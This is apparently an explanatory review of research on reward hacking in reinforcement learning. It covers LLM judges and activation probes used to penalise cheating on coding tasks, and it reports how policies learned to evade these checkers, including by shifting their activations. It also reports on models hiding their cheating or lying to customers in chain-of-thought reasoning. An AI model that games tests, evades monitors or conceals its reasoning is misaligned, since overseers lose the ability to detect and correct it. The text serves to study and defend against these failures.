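They then tried two kinds of checker. One was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, which scored each response from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. A flag from either subtracted 3 points, as many as a correct solution added. The policy answered without writing out any reasoning first, so the judge received only the problem and the answer.

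Most runs were still hacked. The models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the starting model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did worse than models trained in a version of the environment without the loophole.

The checkers were too weak to deter cheating from the start. On a set of sample responses, the judge detected 67.3% of cheating and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other responses. With a penalty of 3, the left side of the deterrence condition is 3 × (0.673 − 0.035) = 1.91. Wong and colleagues report that honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating took off, which makes the right side 3 × 0.65 = 1.95, slightly more than the left. The probe detected only 51% of cheating and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other responses, so its left side was 1.24.

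Evasion then made the checkers less effective. Cheating responses that fooled the judge tended to contain more explanation and more apparent evidence of testing, even though the judge was instructed not to take explanations at face value. The share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a checker to 29% with the judge. Each feature was at most weakly linked to the judge's errors, so correcting for any one of them would probably not have been enough.

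The probe failed in two stages. At first, the policy learned forms of cheating that the probe already misclassified. Once cheating was common, the policy's activations also shifted, so the probe gave the same text lower scores. The policy was exposed to the probe only through the penalties. The shift is worrying because it could also cause errors in other tools that read activations, and it would not be visible in the policy's answers.

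A more specialised probe did better, but only when the team repeated the runs it was trained on. They had trained it on cheating from three of the ten runs without a checker. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, the policy neither cheated nor shifted its activations. In seven runs with different data orders, the probe also suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. The better result is unrealistic in practice, because a developer could rarely afford a full training run just to build a probe and then repeat the run with it.

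### Why accuracy before training was a poor guide

To separate accuracy from evasion, Wong and colleagues built artificial checkers that had the correct label for each response, cheating or not, but reported the wrong one at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The policy could not learn to evade these checkers because their errors followed no pattern.

With the 90% accurate version, a cheating response scored 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest one scored higher, at 1.25. It got 0.5 for compiling and an average of 1.05 for correctness, and lost 0.3 to false alarms.

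With the 70% accurate version, the same calculation gives 1.4 points for cheating and 0.65 for honest work, so this checker should not have deterred cheating. Yet it did at least as well as the real judge, which was 85.7% accurate before training. Real checkers repeat the same mistakes, so the policy can learn to exploit them.

The team also compared four judges given the same instructions. The last column of the table shows the deterrence condition applied to each judge's measured rates, again assuming an honest success rate of 35%.

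| Judge | Accuracy | Cheating detected | False alarms | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.02 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 1.04 |

Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B, even though GLM 5.1 looks like the worst choice here by a small margin. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, which led to less cheating. Wong and colleagues want more judges tested before anyone relies on this pattern. Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but lowered GLM 5.1's.

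Evasion also carried over to judges not used in training. In three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of the other three judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses. Stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced this effect, but it weakens the case for relying on a held-out judge alone. Wong and colleagues could measure the true rate of cheating because they could run every solution against the real tests, whereas a developer with only a second judge would have missed some of the cheating.

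### Stronger penalties and their side effects

A small penalty may do nothing, while a large one can make avoiding the checker more important than solving the task. To study this trade-off, the team measured the checker's share of the reward during the first 20 steps, before cheating appeared:

$$D = \text{average of } \frac{|r_{\text{checker}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

They varied the checker's share by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the checker's score. When the checker had a larger share, fewer runs were hacked (a correlation of −0.65). In runs with a probe, a larger share also went with a larger shift in the activations, although this link was weaker. When penalties were small or rare, the policy did not need to evade detection, because cheating increased its reward even after the occasional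 penalty.

The threshold has a large effect on deterrence. The table shows three settings of the probe, measured on responses to the programming problems.

| Threshold | Cheating detected | False alarms | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13% | 0.8% | 5.3 |
| Medium | 51% | 9.6% | 1.6 |
| Lenient | 88% | 39.7% | 1.3 |

The lenient setting needs the smallest penalty, despite its many false alarms, because it catches much more cheating. The table also shows that a threshold can carry over poorly to new data. The team had set the lenient threshold to give 10% false alarms on the probe's own data, but it gave nearly 40% on programming problems.

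Large penalties caused another kind of failure. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect answers. Suppose every attempt in a group fails the tests. A serious attempt that compiles gets 0.5, but a probe score of 0.3 brings a penalty of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, for a total of −1.3. A one-line answer that compiles but makes no attempt at the problem might get a probe score of only 0.03, for a total of 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. Because the one-line answer scores higher, the update trains the policy to stop attempting the problem.

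In one run, the checker lost much of its ability to detect cheating even though the policy never cheated. The checker, a lenient probe, at first flagged about 60% of responses, all of them honest. By step 400 it flagged almost none, because the policy's activations had shifted. Its detection rate on a fixed set of cheating responses had also fallen, from 89% to 48%. Fewer false alarms increase the reward for honest work, so the policy would not necessarily have started to cheat, but if it had, the probe would have missed about half the cases.

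Developers can check whether a probe still detects cheating by running a fixed set of known cheating responses through the current policy. This does not work for an LLM judge, because its verdicts on old text stay the same however much the policy changes. To check a judge, developers have to collect new responses from the current policy and use tests or human reviewers to identify the ones that cheat.

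### Dropping flagged rollouts

The training system can leave a flagged rollout out of the update instead of penalising it. This puts less pressure on the policy to evade the checker, because a flag no longer lowers its reward. In the programming experiments, dropping rollouts flagged by a probe prevented the shift in activations, but the policy still learned forms of cheating that the probe missed. Dropping rollouts flagged by the LLM judge brought no benefit.

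Dropping flagged rollouts from training is a weak deterrent, because undetected cheating is still rewarded and detected cheating is not penalised. Suppose the task reward is 1, honest work succeeds 35% of the time, the checker catches 90% of cheating, and cheating is still rare. An undetected cheat then scores about 0.65 above its group's average. Averaged over all cheating rollouts, including the 90% that are dropped, the advantage is +0.065, so training still encourages cheating slightly. If the system instead subtracted a penalty of 1 from the reward of each flagged rollout, and 5% of honest rollouts were wrongly flagged, the average advantage of cheating would be about −0.20.

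Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every response that passed by cheating, four of ten runs still ended in reward hacking. The labels did not cover responses that replaced the test function but also solved the problem. These earned full reward, so training reinforced the replacement along with the solution. A wider definition of cheating would have caught them. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded examples with invalid tool calls, because the policy could make such calls to avoid a bad score.

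### The effect of easier tasks

A smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating when honest work succeeds more often. With a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, raising the honest success rate from 20% to 49% lowers the penalty needed from 0.94 to 0.60 times the task reward.

To test this, the team compared three sets of problems, on which the model's starting scores were 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a checker, all runs on the hardest set were hacked, compared with 60% on the easiest. Cheating also began to rise sharply about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and the models trained on it scored about four points higher on the same test problems. Training twice as long, for 800 steps, made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not simply postpone the cheating.

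The deterrence condition cannot explain why 40% of those runs escaped, because without a checker cheating always earns more reward than honest work. More likely, cheating solutions stood out less from the rest of their group, as in the experiments on exposure, and honest solutions became established first. Partial credit for passing some of the tests did not clearly change how often the policy cheated.

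The drawback of easier problems is that a policy learns little from tasks it already solves. A developer could start with easier tasks and gradually introduce harder ones, but the experiments did not test whether cheating would return as the tasks got harder.

### Applying the lessons to other tasks

Wong and colleagues tried their improvements on two tasks outside coding. They lowered the threshold for flagging a response, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. When the checker was a probe, they also dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them.

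In the first task, a model answered medical questions and could earn half of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The original judge detected only 14% of such answers on sample data. Compared with no checker, the improved judge lowered the rate of these answers by 23.2 percentage points and the improved probe by 22.4 points. Both brought the rate to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward.

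In the second task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of facts. Without a checker, the model learned to invent facts, and only 11% of its claims matched the reference text. The original judge did not help. On sample data, it flagged 29% of the biographies with invented facts and 25% of those without. The improved judge lowered the rate of cheating by 86.2 points, but only 32% of the model's claims were then correct, compared with 49% when the reward gave facts and accuracy equal weight. The improved probe lowered the rate of cheating by only nine points. It had detected 68% of cheating in earlier data, but it caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged in training.

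Wong and colleagues recommend using larger judges and testing how well a checker resists evasion as well as how accurate it is. They also advise developers to accept more false alarms to catch more cheating. This makes sense for deterrence, but false alarms can push the policy to evade the probe, as they did in the run where its detection rate fell to 48%. And when real cheating is rare, most of the extra flags will be wrong.

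The study used one small model and loopholes that the researchers understood completely. Cheating by a large coding agent would be more varied and harder to label. A larger model might also evade checkers in more sophisticated ways. None of the methods fully stopped the cheating without some loss of performance.

### Penalising what the model writes in its reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, can help a checker catch cheating. But penalising the model for what it writes there can teach it to cheat without saying so.

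Suppose the task reward and the penalty are both 1, and a checker reads the reasoning. The flag rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Behaviour | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and says so | 95% | 0.05 |
| Works honestly, with 35% success | 5% | 0.30 |
| Cheats without saying so | 20% | 0.80 |

The penalty makes open cheating the worst option but still leaves the model better off cheating silently than not cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). As Wong and colleagues summarise it, penalising cheating found in the reasoning can teach the model to obscure its reasoning without stopping the cheating.

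Google published a more recent example in October 2026. According to Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run as small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

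If hacking grew by the same 26%, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. A developer who tracked only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved a lot when it was in fact cheating more. In a comparable Google run where the scoring did not use the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

OpenAI has also accidentally graded written reasoning while training some models, and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. An outside review, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The harm probably depends on how much the content of the reasoning affects the reward.

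### Judging only the actions

Developers can avoid direct pressure on the reasoning by giving the checker only the actions and their results, such as commands, file edits and the final message. A model that copies a leaked solution then receives the same penalty whether or not it mentioned the plan in its reasoning. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert people, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward. If that monitor finds plans to cheat that the action checker missed, the developer learns that the detection rate is falling.

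Showing the checker only the outputs protects the reasoning only partly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) found that this setup can also lead a model to obscure its reasoning. One explanation is that training applies the same advantage to the whole rollout, including the reasoning. If open plans to cheat usually come before actions that the checker catches, the penalty makes those plans less likely too. When a cheat follows innocent-looking reasoning and escapes the checker, training reinforces that reasoning.

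Reasoning can become misleading even without a checker. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common way to keep training stable. One 32-billion-parameter model trained this way cheated while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This happened less often without the penalty. The original model would rarely write about cheating, so the penalty may have kept the trained model's reasoning similar to the original's even after its actions had changed.

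Monitoring the reasoning may also become harder as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make monitoring less useful: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning shows. Better pretraining and some architecture changes strengthened the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could strengthen the second. These abilities are only indirect measures, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. They are also easy to overlook. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its reasoning, but the benchmark that measures this did not exist when Google released the model.

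Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) began with a version of GPT-OSS-120B that concealed product defects from customers and had learned to make its strategy hard to see in its reasoning. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 39.5% of these lies. After 700 steps of training for more open reasoning, the model lied in 24.5% of conversations and the monitor caught 93.1% of the lies. Undetected lies per 100 conversations fell from about 34 to fewer than two. The experiment involved customer support, and the model had learned from documents about a monitor to hide its strategy, so a coding agent that had learned to evade penalties might be harder to correct.
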